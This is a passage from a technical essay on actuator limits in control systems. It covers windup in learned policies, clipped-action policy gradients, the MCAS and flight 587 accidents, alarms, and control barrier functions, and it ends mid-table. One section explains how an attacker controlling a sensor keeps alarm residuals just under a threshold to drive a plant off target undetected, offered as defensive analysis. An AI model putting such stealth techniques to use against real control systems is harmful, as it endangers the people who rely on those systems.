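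One of the simple controllers became unstable even though it had no integral term. Sarhadi takes this as evidence that windup can occur without one, but the controller used only the current error and turning rate, so it had no memory that could build up. The stored quantity was the rudder's position, which lagged behind the request. The controller's failure looks more like the oscillation that rate limits cause, and it suggests that a memoryless policy can be free of windup in the narrow sense and still fail when it saturates.

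### Memory in learned policies

A policy that computes each action from the current observation alone has no integral term. If the clamp cuts its request from 15 to 1, the original 15 doesn't carry over to the next step. But many learned policies do have memory, in various forms.

Windup enters a learned controller most directly through an integral input. Designers sometimes add the running total of the error to the policy's observations so that the policy can remove a steady offset. This total winds up exactly as it does in a PI controller. It can also reach values far outside those that occurred in training, where the network's response is unpredictable. Because the total is computed outside the network, either anti-windup method can correct it.

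A recurrent network instead carries an internal state from step to step and learns what to store there. How badly this state winds up depends on how fast it fades. If the integral term in the first example decayed with a time constant of 10 seconds, the output would leave its maximum about 6 seconds after the reversal, rather than 80. But a state that fades can't fully remove a steady offset, so training may favour one that lasts.

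A controller that adapts online has a third kind of memory, its estimate of how the plant responds. Suppose one unit of output moves the plant by one unit. The controller requests 5, but the clamp passes only 1, so the plant moves by 1. If the controller compares that movement with its request, its estimate of the plant's response will be one fifth of the true value. To move the plant by 0.1, it will then request 0.5 and move the plant five times as far as intended.

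The remedy in all three cases is to update the controller's memory with the action that the plant actually received. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives this remedy for digital controllers whose next output depends on their earlier ones. Its method avoids measuring the applied action by passing each requested action through a copy of the actuator's limits inside the controller and storing the result. Part of the windup returns if the copy is inaccurate, for example if it assumes that a valve opens to 100% when wear limits it to 80%. A recurrent policy can receive the last applied action as an extra input, but its training must include saturation for it to learn what that input means.

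*Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) shows why that experience matters. Its policy is a PID controller, which is a PI controller with an added term for the error's rate of change. Reinforcement learning tunes the controller's gains, including the anti-windup gain, which sets the strength of the back-calculation. As long as the output stays within its limits, the anti-windup gain doesn't affect it, so the gain's gradient is zero and training never changes it. The target usually switched between 1 and 1.5, but in 10% of the training runs it jumped to 3 to provoke saturation. Training then changed the anti-windup and integral gains substantially, and the integral term reset faster than with the initial settings.

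Other designs attach a classical anti-windup component to the learned part. *Advanced control based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), which controls an engine's throttle valve, runs an integrator with anti-windup alongside a recurrent network. Each gets a fixed share of the permitted range, so their sum always stays within it, and the training data already reflect this division. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model of how a vehicle's speed responds, then uses it to set up a PI controller whose integral action takes the clamped output as its input.

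A bounded output layer is another way to handle windup. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) compares a PID controller with a network that adapts its weights during operation. The PID controller's output was at its limits for 14.5% of a one-minute run, and this saturation invalidates the usual stability proof. The network's output passes through a tanh function and stayed below 0.95, so its stability proof held for the whole run without a separate anti-windup component. The network's weights, which act as its memory, also stayed bounded.

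Direct experiments on windup in recurrent policies are scarce. A convincing experiment would involve training the same recurrent network with and without the applied action as an input, holding each version in saturation for different lengths of time, and measuring how long it takes to recover. Until such results exist, the main argument that these policies wind up is the analogy with the integral term, so there is good reason to include a long period of saturation in acceptance tests.

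### Which action should the learning algorithm use?

Clipping also affects how a policy learns. Take a policy that draws its action a from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A *policy gradient* method tries an action, observes the return Q (the total reward that follows) and shifts the mean in proportion to

Q (a - μ)/σ².

The mean thus moves towards actions with high returns. If a limiter clips the action before the plant receives it, the designer has to decide whether *a* in this formula is the requested or the applied action. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) lists both as common practice.

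For learning, the requested action is the correct choice, because the gradient formula adjusts the probabilities of the actions the policy itself chose. The clip then counts as part of the environment, which responds to a request of 3 exactly as it does to a request of 1. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2018) justifies this treatment. For memory, the controller needs the applied action instead.

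Using the applied action in the formula introduces a systematic error, or bias. Suppose the limits are -1 and 1, μ and σ are both 1, and every action earns a return of 10. No action is better than another, so the mean should stay where it is on average. It does when the formula uses requested actions, because a - μ averages zero. After clipping, a - μ averages -0.39, so the formula pushes the mean inwards. If every action earned -10, it would push the mean outwards.

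*Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) and *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) attribute the bias to a different source, following a 2017 analysis by Chou, Maturana and Scherer. In that analysis, the estimate is biased because a - μ uses the requested action while Q is the return of the clipped action, and the two actions have different values. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) instead assumes that the environment does the clipping, so requests of 3 and 1 have the same value by definition and the bias disappears.

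Fujita and Maeda's premise holds in the usual case, where returns come from the clipped environment. The bias can still appear if a second network estimates Q and assigns different values to requests of 1 and 3. Designers can avoid most of the problem by storing the requested action and keeping any such estimate constant beyond the limits.

Even an unbiased estimate is noisy. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and an upper limit of 1, requests of 1.1 and 3 have the same effect, but the formula gives the second almost three times the weight. Fujita and Maeda replace these weights with their average, about 1.5, for every request above the limit. They prove that this leaves the estimate's expected value unchanged and never increases its variance.

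The tests covered ten simulated tasks, with 50 training runs each. The change significantly improved learning over the first million steps on seven tasks with PPO and on four with TRPO, an older algorithm. Many of the gains were modest. On a walking humanoid, the change raised PPO's average score by 11% over a million steps and by 17% over ten million. On one of the harder tasks, getting a humanoid to stand up, PPO did slightly worse with the change over ten million steps. The change makes little difference when requests rarely exceed the limits or when each update averages over many samples, which may explain why TRPO, with its much larger batches, benefited less.

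### Action windup

The mean can still move past the limits when the gradient is unbiased or less noisy. Suppose full output is the best action in some state. Every sample below the limit then loses some reward, and moving the mean outwards makes such samples rarer. With a limit of 1 and σ = 0.5, half the samples fall below the limit when the mean is at 1. The share drops to 2.3% at a mean of 2 and to about one in 30,000 at a mean of 3.

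By then the policy has practically stopped exploring in that state. Almost every sample has the same effect on the plant, so the returns contain no information about whether a smaller action would be better. If the rest of the policy later changes so that full output becomes a mistake, training has almost no signal to correct it.

Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, call this *action windup* and compare it to integrator windup. In both cases a quantity grows beyond a limit because the excess has no effect. The analogy is weaker for recovery, because an integral term unwinds by itself once the error reverses, whereas a mean far beyond the limit may never return. The excess is also stored in the network's weights, so it stops changing when training ends. A deployed policy with this fault commands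 full output in states where it should not, rather than responding late as a controller with integrator windup does.

Deterministic policies have a similar difficulty. Many algorithms train them by calculating how a small change in the network's output would change the expected return. If that calculation includes the clip, it multiplies the result by the clip's slope, which is 1 inside the limits and 0 outside. A network that requests more than the upper limit therefore learns nothing from the return about whether it should request less.

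Replacing the clip with a tanh function softens the problem but doesn't remove it:

| Raw network output | Action with clip | Slope of clip | Action with tanh | Slope of tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 |

Learning through the tanh function is about 5,000 times slower at a raw output of 5 than at zero. Williams and colleagues point out that nothing stops the raw output from growing further.

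Their own remedy is a penalty on the mean, which is zero until the mean reaches 90% of the limit and then grows with the square of the excess. The training algorithm doubles the penalty's weight when the average excess is too large and halves it when the excess is small. The penalty acts only during training, and the clamp still guarantees that the output stays within the limit.

The penalty was tested on a simulated space shuttle that had to glide as far north as possible and end its descent at a set height and speed. Without the penalty, the mean drifted past the limit in several parts of the flight and never came back. Over 1,000 test flights with varied starting conditions, the average return was 34.67 with the penalty and 28.65 without it, and the number of flights that missed the final conditions fell from seven to none. The effect is large, but it comes from a single task, and the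 1,000 flights varied the starting conditions rather than the training run. A second training run without the penalty might have drifted less.

*Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022) penalises the squared difference between the requested and the applied action, which resembles back-calculation even more closely. The penalty is zero while the requested action stays within the limits, so training proceeds as usual, and it supplies the gradient that clipping removes when the action exceeds them. The task was to heat and cool a simulated bedroom, with action limits that tightened when the room became too warm or too cold.

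The resulting policies reached good performance up to six or seven times faster than ordinary ones. Part of this gain must come from the tightening limits, which gave the policies expert knowledge that the ordinary ones lacked. Policies that had the same limits but received the penalty through the reward are a fairer comparison, and the new method was still two to three times faster than those. But it was not clearly better in the end. The best policy over the first 500 days' worth of training data had the penalty in its reward, although one of the four settings of that approach did much worse than the rest.

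Another remedy is to sample actions from a distribution that covers only the allowed range, such as a Beta distribution. No action then needs clipping, which removes the bias caused by actions beyond the limits. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning*, which trains a four-legged robot to ride a skateboard, recommends the Beta distribution because a normal distribution needs more careful reward design. According to the paper, a wide normal distribution produces more samples outside the limits, which can widen it further.

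Fujita and Maeda object that a Beta distribution has to become almost deterministic to choose actions close to a limit most of the time, which leaves little exploration. A clipped normal distribution can put much of its probability exactly on the limit and still try other actions. The better choice therefore depends on whether good behaviour in the task requires actions at the limit. Fujita and Maeda also noted in 2018 that normal distributions remained dominant despite the improvements Chou and colleagues had reported with the Beta distribution.

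### Policies that act at their limits

In many benchmark tasks, learned policies apparently do choose actions near their limits. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues studied *bang-bang* control, in which the output is always at one extreme or the other. They trained policies on a standard set of simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, and recorded the actions. Policies that could choose any value in the permitted range consistently chose values near its ends, most clearly in walking, running on four legs and spinning an object with a finger.

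A modified policy could pick only the minimum or maximum action for each motor. It generally did as well as the original across four quite different training algorithms, including PPO.

Two-valued policies may do well because they explore better, which could hide a disadvantage in their final behaviour. To check this, Seyde and colleagues trained two-valued policies to imitate finished policies that could use the full range of actions. The imitators did well on every task except humanoid walking, so the finished policies must already have relied mostly on extreme actions.

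Optimal control theory predicts that the best action is often at a limit. In many mechanical systems, an action's effect on the motion is proportional to the action's size. If the reward depends only on the state, the best action at each moment maximises p × a, where a is the action, between -1 and 1, and p is the value of a push in the positive direction. The maximum is at a = 1 whenever p is positive and at a = -1 whenever p is negative, even if p is close to zero.

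Adding a penalty of a² changes the policy's objective to p × a - a², and the best action becomes p/2 as long as that is within the limits. For p = 0.6, the action falls from 1 to 0.3. If the penalty is instead proportional to the size of a, the best action is usually either zero or one of the limits.

For a policy that behaves this way, the clamp sets the size of nearly every action, so changing U changes the machine's ordinary behaviour as well as its worst case. The policy also cannot push any harder in the direction it is already pushing. A rate limiter delays abrupt switches between extremes more than any other request, because they are the largest and fastest changes possible. Any integral term or other memory in the loop will spend much of its time in saturation.

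Learned policies don't always act at their limits. The policy that Rodrigues trained to damp a beam stayed far below its cap in the simplest simulation. In Seyde and colleagues' experiments, a policy used extreme actions to swing up a pole on a cart, but almost none while balancing it. That task penalises large actions, and the two-valued policy scored lower because it could not make small corrections.

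Most of the evidence comes from simulators, where switching a motor back and forth does no damage. On real hardware it wastes energy and wears out parts, so designers have good reason to penalise it. Li and van Kampen penalised changes in the action because neural controllers in earlier studies of aircraft, quadrotors and spacecraft had switched frequently when the tracking error was close to zero. But Seyde and colleagues found that penalties on actions can discourage a policy from exploring. A policy that avoids large actions from the start may never learn that the task requires them, so the penalty must be strong enough to prevent needless switching but weak enough for the policy to find the manoeuvres it needs.

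## Harm done by actions that are each within the limits

Lag and windup begin when a controller commands more than its limits allow, but actions that all comply with the limits can also cause harm. Small actions can add up, a controller can use an allowance again each time it resets, and well-timed reversals can make a plant swing much further than a steady push would.

### Small steps that add up

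If a plant keeps whatever each action adds, N actions of size U move it by N times U. This is the borderline case a = 1 of the model with one state variable. If harm begins at a distance M, the plant reaches it in M/U steps, so the cap on each action delays harm but does not prevent it.

Actions that are each within the limits can add up to harm when their effects accumulate. For example, an electric motor tilts an airliner's horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to balance the aircraft, and the stabilizer stays where the motor leaves it. Suppose a controller may tilt it by at most 0.01 degrees per step, acts 50 times a second, and endangers the aircraft once the stabilizer is five degrees out of place. If the controller keeps tilting it in one direction, the aircraft is in danger after 10 seconds. Lowering the cap to 0.001 degrees extends this to 100 seconds, but no cap above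 zero prevents it.

The extra time helps only if somebody checks the stabilizer often enough and can still correct it. How fast the stabilizer can drift under a per-step cap also depends on how often the controller acts. If an engineer speeds up the policy from 50 to 500 steps a second and leaves the cap unchanged, the stabilizer can drift ten times as fast.

A rate limit on the action adds very little protection here. If the action can change by at most a tenth of U per step, it reaches U after ten steps, and by then the plant has moved 5.5U instead of 10U. That delays the harm by four and a half steps, whether the dangerous distance is 100U or 10,000U.

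A policy can cause this kind of harm with actions well below the limit. Suppose its actions contain random errors of about 0.1U and a constant bias of 0.01U. After 100 steps, the random errors and the bias have each typically moved the plant by about U. After 10,000 steps, the random errors have moved it by only about 10U, because they mostly cancel, while the bias has moved it by 100U. The bias is hard to notice in individual actions because at any single step it is a tenth the size of the random errors.

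### An allowance that resets

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) tilted the stabilizer to lower the nose when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea after a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), from the official Indonesian investigation, describes how MCAS worked.

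MCAS could act when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer by an amount that depended on the angle and the airspeed. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, which also reset the function. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS could move the stabilizer again, with the full limit available. The designers assumed that the pilots would use the switch to fully restore the aircraft's balance each time.

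The original limit was 0.6 degrees per activation, according to a Seattle Times article reposted as *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*. In March 2016, during development, Boeing raised it to as much as 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed. The stabilizer's range is 17.1 degrees, so seven activations of 2.5 degrees in the same direction would exceed it.

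The effect of the change depends on how much the pilots undo. Suppose the stabilizer starts five degrees from its nose-down stop, and the pilots restore the same amount after each activation:

| Restored after each activation | Reaches the stop with a limit of 0.6° | Reaches the stop with a limit of 2.5° |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5° or more | never | never |
| 1.5° | never | at activation 4 |
| 0.5° | at activation 45 | at activation 3 |
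| nothing | at activation 9 | at activation 2 |

Pilots who correct only partly have three or four chances to work out what is wrong with the larger allowance, and many with the smaller one.

Boeing's hazard assessment considered two failures, a single MCAS activation that ran to its maximum and a single activation that ran for three seconds. Boeing rated both "major" before the stabilizer limit changed and kept the ratings afterwards. Its engineers decided that the three-second case needed no new piloted simulation at low speed, because the stabilizer would not reach the new limit in that time. This is true of one three-second movement, but it doesn't account for repeated movements.

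Accounts of the simulator tests disagree. Boeing told investigators that it had let the function run to its full authority and beyond before the test pilots responded, and that they could recover with the control column alone. But according to the final report's findings, as AirInsight reproduces them, the tests never included a movement to the full 2.5 degrees. According to the same findings, repeated activations without adequate correction would drive the stabilizer to its maximum deflection. The tests also left out the other warnings that a faulty angle sensor would trigger, such as disagreeing airspeeds and a shaking control column.

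After the accident, investigators and Boeing tested the scenario in a simulator. Two uncorrected activations made the control column "too heavy" to move, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*.

On other 737s, pulling the column back stops any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so on the MAX Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active. The pilots could still cut power to the stabilizer motor with two switches between the seats, but they had to recognise the problem first.

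Fortune (2018) reported from the early flight data that on flight 610 the captain's angle sensor read more than 20 degrees higher than the other, and that the trim system moved over 30 times while the pilots kept countering it. In the cockpit recording, the first officer works through an unreliable-airspeed checklist for several minutes. About a minute before the recording ends, the captain asked him to take over the controls, and about 40 seconds later he exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down. This could happen without MCAS exceeding its limit, because the limit applied to each activation and not to their sum.

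### Reversals at the wrong frequency

Actions that cancel out on average can also do damage. Many plants swing around their resting point before they settle, and the *damping ratio* ζ measures how quickly the swings die away. Each swing to one side is smaller than the previous swing to the other side by the factor

q = exp(-πζ/√(1 - ζ²)),

which is about 0.85 for a damping ratio of 0.05.

Let D be the deflection that a steady push of size U eventually produces. If the push comes suddenly, the plant overshoots and peaks at D(1 + q), or 1.85D. Suppose the push reverses at exactly that moment. The plant's new resting point is -D, which is 2.85D away, so it overshoots by 0.85 times that distance and reaches 3.44D on the other side. Every further reversal at a peak adds to the swing, which approaches

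D(1 + q)/(1 - q) = 12.7D.

Engineers often get the same number from (4/π)/(2ζ). The factor 4/π is the size of the main sine wave within a square wave, and 1/(2ζ) is the amplification of a sine wave at the plant's natural frequency. Better damping helps a great deal:

| Full pushes in alternating directions | Peak for ζ = 0.05 | Peak for ζ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9D | 1.5D |
| 2 | 3.4D | 2.3D |
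| 3 | 4.8D | 2.8D |
| 5 | 6.9D | 3.1D |
| 10 | 10.1D | 3.2D |
| no end | 12.7D | 3.2D |

A rate limit can prevent this build-up because it shrinks fast reversals, but it has to be very strict. For ζ = 0.05, the oscillation stays below D only if the limiter takes about four of the plant's natural cycles to go from full push in one direction to full push in the other. A limiter that slow would also rule out most useful corrections.

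### American Airlines flight 587

On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300-600 lost its vertical stabilizer, the upright fin at the tail, shortly after leaving New York. All 260 people aboard and five on the ground died. *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (NTSB, 2004), the US accident board's report, explains how the aircraft met the wake of a Boeing 747 and the first officer responded with full right rudder, followed by four more full deflections in alternating directions. The fin broke off within about seven seconds of the first deflection.

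The aircraft had a limiter on its rudder, the hinged rear part of the fin. Below 165 knots the rudder could turn 30 degrees either way. At 250 knots, roughly the speed at the time, the limit was 9.3 degrees. Investigators estimated that the rudder reached 10 to 11 degrees. An Airbus analysis found that the first officer had pressed the pedals with up to 140 pounds of force, when about 30 would have reached the limit, and that the control cable stretched each time. So the rudder went slightly past its listed limit, but most of the damage came from the order and timing of the inputs.

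The important quantity was the *sideslip*, the angle between the direction an aircraft points and the direction it moves through the air. It peaked at about 5 degrees early in the sequence, was about 7 degrees about three and a half seconds later, and had reached 11 to 12 degrees when the fin began to break. According to the NTSB, the wake alone would have produced less than 2.5 degrees. Neither the wake nor the first rudder input was enough to break the fin. If the first officer had stopped making rudder inputs at any point before the break, the aircraft's natural stability would have brought the sideslip back to nearly zero.

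The aircraft settled by itself, so the cap on the rudder also limited the sideslip, but to a level higher than the fin could withstand.

The fin was not defective. Its designers had calculated a *limit load*, the greatest load they expected in service, and the rules required the fin to survive one and a half times that. It broke at about twice the limit load. A fin of the same type had broken at a similar load in a factory test in 1986.

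The design rules covered only one rudder manoeuvre, in which the pilot pushes the pedal fully and holds it while the aircraft swings past its steady sideslip and settles, then returns the rudder to neutral. The first swing typically reaches 1.5 to 1.6 times the steady sideslip, so q is between 0.5 and 0.6. By the formula above, five perfectly timed full inputs would reach 2.9 to 3.7 times the steady sideslip, roughly twice the peak in that manoeuvre. This fits the estimated load surprisingly well, but the fit is partly luck, because the limit load at the critical attachments had been set by a sideways gust and the first officer's timing was not perfect.

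At the public hearing, an engineer from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, called alternating rudder inputs an extreme manoeuvre. He said nothing in the record since 1953 had suggested the rules for the fin were inadequate. But that record covered only the sequences of rudder inputs that pilots had made, and alternating inputs were very rare.

### How the rudder limiter made reversals easier

Airbus had changed the limiter between two versions of the aircraft. On the older A300, full rudder always took four inches of pedal movement and 125 pounds of force, but the same pedal movement turned the rudder less at high speed. On the A300-600, the limiter instead restricted how far the pedal could move. At 250 knots, full rudder took 1.2 inches and 32 pounds, including the 22 pounds needed to start the pedal moving.

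Both versions had the same limit of 9.3 degrees at that speed, but the work of pushing the pedal all the way fell from 294 pound-inches in the older version to 32 in the newer one. A calculation based only on the size of the output would give both the same safety rating. The older pedals had discouraged rapid full reversals because they were tiring to push, and the newer limiter removed most of that resistance. The NTSB thought the light, short pedal movement had probably helped to keep the reversals going.

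The limit also weakened the *yaw damper*, which automatically moves the rudder by small amounts to calm side-to-side swings. On the A300-600, a pilot who kept pressing the pedal at the limit could override the damper and hold the rudder fully deflected. Simulations for the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) indicated that the damper would otherwise have moved the rudder partly back, which would have reduced the build-up without preventing it. Similarly, when a clamp applies to the sum of a learned input and a trusted controller's output, a large learned input can hold the sum at the limit despite the controller's corrections.

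Pilots had misunderstood what the limiter was for. An American Airlines manager responsible for A300 fleet standards testified that "the pilots think that the rudder limiter will protect the aircraft structurally". Many also believed that the structure could withstand any control input below the *design maneuvering speed*, and flight 587 was below it. That speed is calculated for one full input about one axis, followed by a return to steady flight. The NTSB found that official guidance encouraged the mistake, since an FAA handbook said the aircraft was protected under "any combination of flight control usage".

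A limiter that adjusts to the system's state can also lag behind changes in that state. On American Airlines flight 903 in 1997, the rudder exceeded its design limit by about 8 degrees twice and by about 5 degrees twice, according to the NTSB (2022). The limiter responded slowly, and airspeed changes quickly when an aircraft is out of control. Even allowing for the slow response, the rudder seemed to have moved further than it should have.

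### Why alarms miss slow changes

An operator could accept loose limits on actions and rely on an alarm to catch harmful sequences. Most such alarms compare each measurement with a prediction and sound if the difference, called the *residual*, exceeds a threshold. Ordinary noise also produces residuals, so the threshold has to be high enough to avoid constant false alarms.

A sudden sensor error is much easier to catch than a slow one. Take a plant with a = 0.9, and an estimator that predicts each measurement and then corrects its state estimate by 0.3 times the residual. If a sensor suddenly starts reading 4 too high, the residual jumps by 4. After a few steps, the estimator has adapted to the false reading, so the residual has fallen to 1 and the estimate is wrong by 3. If the same error builds up gradually, the residual never rises much above 1. An alarm set at 3 would catch the jump,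 but would catch the gradual error only if noise pushed the residual over the threshold.

An attacker who controls the sensor can do better by choosing each false reading to keep the residual just under 3. In the same plant, this shifts the estimate by up to 0.9 per step. The controller counters the apparent drift with a constant push of 0.9, which a clamp of 1 allows. The plant ends up 9 units from its operating point while the estimate still shows it on target.

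Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, turned this kind of calculation into a general method for linear systems. They point out that an attack that never triggers the alarm can be detected because the usual false alarms stop, so they study attacks that leave the alarm rate unchanged. With normally distributed noise and a threshold of three standard deviations, that rate is one alarm in about 370 steps.

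The resulting errors have no absolute bound, because the alarm registers only that a residual has crossed the threshold. On the few steps when an alarm is expected anyway, the attacker can make the residual as large as he likes. Murguia and Ruths therefore calculate an ellipsoid for the errors that arise when the residuals and the noise stay within ranges that contain them with a chosen probability. They then choose the estimator's correction factors to make the ellipsoid as small as possible. In the one-variable example, a smaller factor would reduce the influence of false readings but also make the estimator adjust more slowly to true ones.

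### Alarms that add up the deviations

A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is a better detector of small persistent errors. It keeps a running total

S(k) = max(0, S(k-1) + r(k) - b),

where r is the residual and b is a small allowance that drains the total while the plant behaves normally. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ. A second total does the same for negative residuals.

With b = 0.5, τ = 5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the pair of totals gives a false alarm about every 465 steps, slightly less often than the simple alarm. A residual held just under 3 now adds 2.5 per step and triggers the alarm at the third step. But a residual held at 0.5 adds nothing and goes undetected indefinitely. The attacker can also use up the threshold of 5 once, at the moment when it does the most damage. If the attacker avoids every alarm, and leaving aside the effect of noise on the plant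 itself, the largest errors are:

| Plant | Alarm on each residual | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 9 | 3 |
| a = 1 | 90 after 100 steps | 16.5 after 100 steps |
| a = 1.1 | grows exponentially | grows exponentially, about 12 steps later |

The CUSUM reduces the possible harm by a useful factor, but it cannot change which of the three cases applies. While an attacker controls the residual, the estimator no longer corrects its errors, and they grow or shrink as the plant's deviations do. If the plant is open-loop unstable, a small hidden error can therefore grow without limit, as Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues found for bounded inputs. A smaller b would catch smaller errors, but avoiding false alarms would then require a larger τ, which would delay the alarm.

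Neither type of alarm works if both values being compared contain the same error. The angle sensor on flight 610 had two resolvers (internal measuring devices) on a single vane. At the workshop that had repaired the sensor, investigators showed that one wrong switch setting could give both resolvers the same error, which was 25 degrees in their trial. The standard calibration and release tests did not reveal the error, and comparing the two resolvers would not have either.

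Comparing the sensors on the two sides of the aircraft would have worked. Boeing had specified a warning for when they differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, but the software activated it only for airlines that had bought an optional display. About a fifth of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air had not. Even when active, such a warning would miss a permanent difference of 9 degrees.

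Human supervisors can also miss failures that develop slowly. Autopilot engineers call a failure that drives a control to its limit at full speed a *hardover*, and one that moves it gradually a *slowover*. An airworthiness rule that KNKT quotes forbids an automatic flight guidance system from causing hazardous deviations when it malfunctions, but assumes that the pilot begins to correct the problem within a reasonable time. That assumption suits a hardover, because an aircraft that rolls at 10 degrees per second is banked at 30 degrees after three seconds, and the crew will have noticed. At half a degree per second, the aircraft takes a minute to reach the same angle, and a crew busy with a checklist may not notice until late. A realistic slowover test therefore has to start timing when the fault begins, since most of the delay may come before the pilot notices.

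### Which limits stop which patterns

A cumulative budget, which caps the total of actions or effects over a period, covers some of these gaps. If the budget limits the net total, a push to the left cancels an equal push to the right, so a series of full reversals uses almost none of it. A gross total counts every movement regardless of direction, so it would eventually stop the reversals, but a controller would also use up the budget when it corrects its own mistakes.

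| Pattern | Magnitude limit | Rate limit | Cumulative budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Caps its size | Spreads it over time, so a supervisor can respond | Little effect if the jump is smaller than the budget |
| Slow ramp | Stops the action growing past the cap, but its effects can still add up | No effect if the ramp is slower than the limit | Stops it when the total runs out |
| Repeated step | No effect if each step is within the cap | Slows each step but allows any number of them | Stops it, unless the budget resets between steps |
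| Fast reversal | Caps each push, but the plant can swing much further | Shrinks it if the limit is strict enough, but adds lag | A net total misses it; a gross total stops it, perhaps too late |

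## Limits that depend on the state or on a running total

A fixed limit permits the same actions in every state, but an action that is harmless in one state can be fatal in another. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. It can safely accelerate if a wall is 200 metres ahead, but not if the wall is 26 metres ahead. To keep the system in safe states, a limit has to change with the state or with the actions the policy has already taken.

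### Bounds that change with the state

The unstable plant x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) shows how much such a limit can achieve. With a fixed clamp of 1, a hostile policy pushes this plant beyond recovery in eight steps. Now add a rule that the next state must lie between -9 and 9, which means

-9 - 1.1x ≤ u ≤ 9 - 1.1x.

When x is near zero, this rule has no effect. At x = 8 it lowers the largest permitted push from 1 to 0.2, and at x = 9 it permits only actions between -1 and -0.9. No sequence of permitted actions can take the plant out of the range, even though the actuator is no stronger. The rule works because 9 lies inside the recoverable set, |x| < 10. If the designer had chosen 12, the rule would require a correction of 1.2 at the edge, which is more than the clamp allows.

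The limit also has to depend on the right state variables. The rudder limiter on the A300-600 changed with airspeed but not with sideslip, the angle that built up until the fin broke.

Di Natale and colleagues used simple rules of this kind for their simulated bedroom. The permitted heating power starts to fall once the room is more than m degrees above its comfort range, and reaches zero at n degrees above. With m = 0 and n = 0.5, the heating may run at up to 75% power when the room is a quarter of a degree too warm, and must be off at half a degree. A corresponding rule forces the heating on when the room is too cold.

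The ordinary policies in the same study had only fixed limits. Before training, one of them heated the room at a roughly constant rate until the temperature went off the published chart, while the new rules forced the other untrained policies to stop heating. The benefit was less clear after training on 500 days' worth of data. Policies were scored on energy use and discomfort combined, with higher scores being better. The best scores of two ordinary policies were -2.64 and -2.75. With m = 0, the score rose from -2.85 for n = 1, the loosest rule, to -2.46 for n = 0.1, so the loosest rule did slightly worse than the fixed limits alone. The two ordinary policies differed only in their random seeds, so a gap of 0.1 between two scores may be chance.

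Sunshine around noon sometimes pushed the room's temperature in and out of the restricted range, which switched the heating on and off. The rules also don't guarantee anything about the temperature, because the sun can keep warming a room after the heating stops. The designers chose the rules by judgement, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is an uncomfortable bedroom.

### The nearest safe action

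A safety filter uses a model of the plant to compute which actions are safe in the current state. It passes the policy's proposal unchanged if that proposal keeps the plant in a chosen set of recoverable states. Otherwise it outputs the nearest action that does.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a widely used way to build such a filter. The designer picks a function h of the state that is positive inside the chosen set, zero on its edge and negative outside. This h is a *control barrier function* if every state has at least one permitted action that satisfies

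dh/dt ≥ -αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. (The general theory allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Deep inside the set, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all, so the plant cannot cross.

For the car, let D be the distance to the wall, s the speed, b the strongest braking and u the acceleration. A suitable function is

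h = D - s²/(2b),

the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Hobbs and colleagues use the same function in other units. As the car moves, D shrinks at rate s and the stopping distance changes at rate su/b, so dh/dt = -s - su/b. The barrier condition then becomes a cap on acceleration that depends on the state:

u ≤ b(αh/s - 1).

At 20 m/s with b = 8, and for a policy that can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the caps are:

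| Distance to wall | Distance left after a stop | Cap for α = 1 | Cap for α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | no effect | no effect |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | no effect |
| 35 m | 10 m | -4 m/s² | no effect |
| 30 m | 5 m | -6 m/s² | 0 |
| 26 m | 1 m | -7.6 m/s² | -6.4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | -8 m/s² | -8 m/s² |

The smaller α is, the earlier and more gently the filter brakes. Regardless of α, it requires exactly 8 m/s² of braking at the edge, which the brakes can deliver, so an allowed action always exists.

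With several actuators, finding the nearest safe action becomes a *quadratic program*. The filter minimises the squared distance from the proposed action, and for most mechanical systems the barrier condition is a linear inequality in u. Standard solvers are fast enough to solve such problems inside a control loop.

### Brakes that take time to build up

Real brakes do not reach full force at once, and a designer may slow them further with a rate limit. The car then travels some distance before it brakes fully. If the policy was accelerating at that moment, the car first has to stop accelerating, so the stopping distance depends on the current acceleration as well as the speed. From 20 m/s it is:

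| Fastest change in acceleration | While coasting | While accelerating at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
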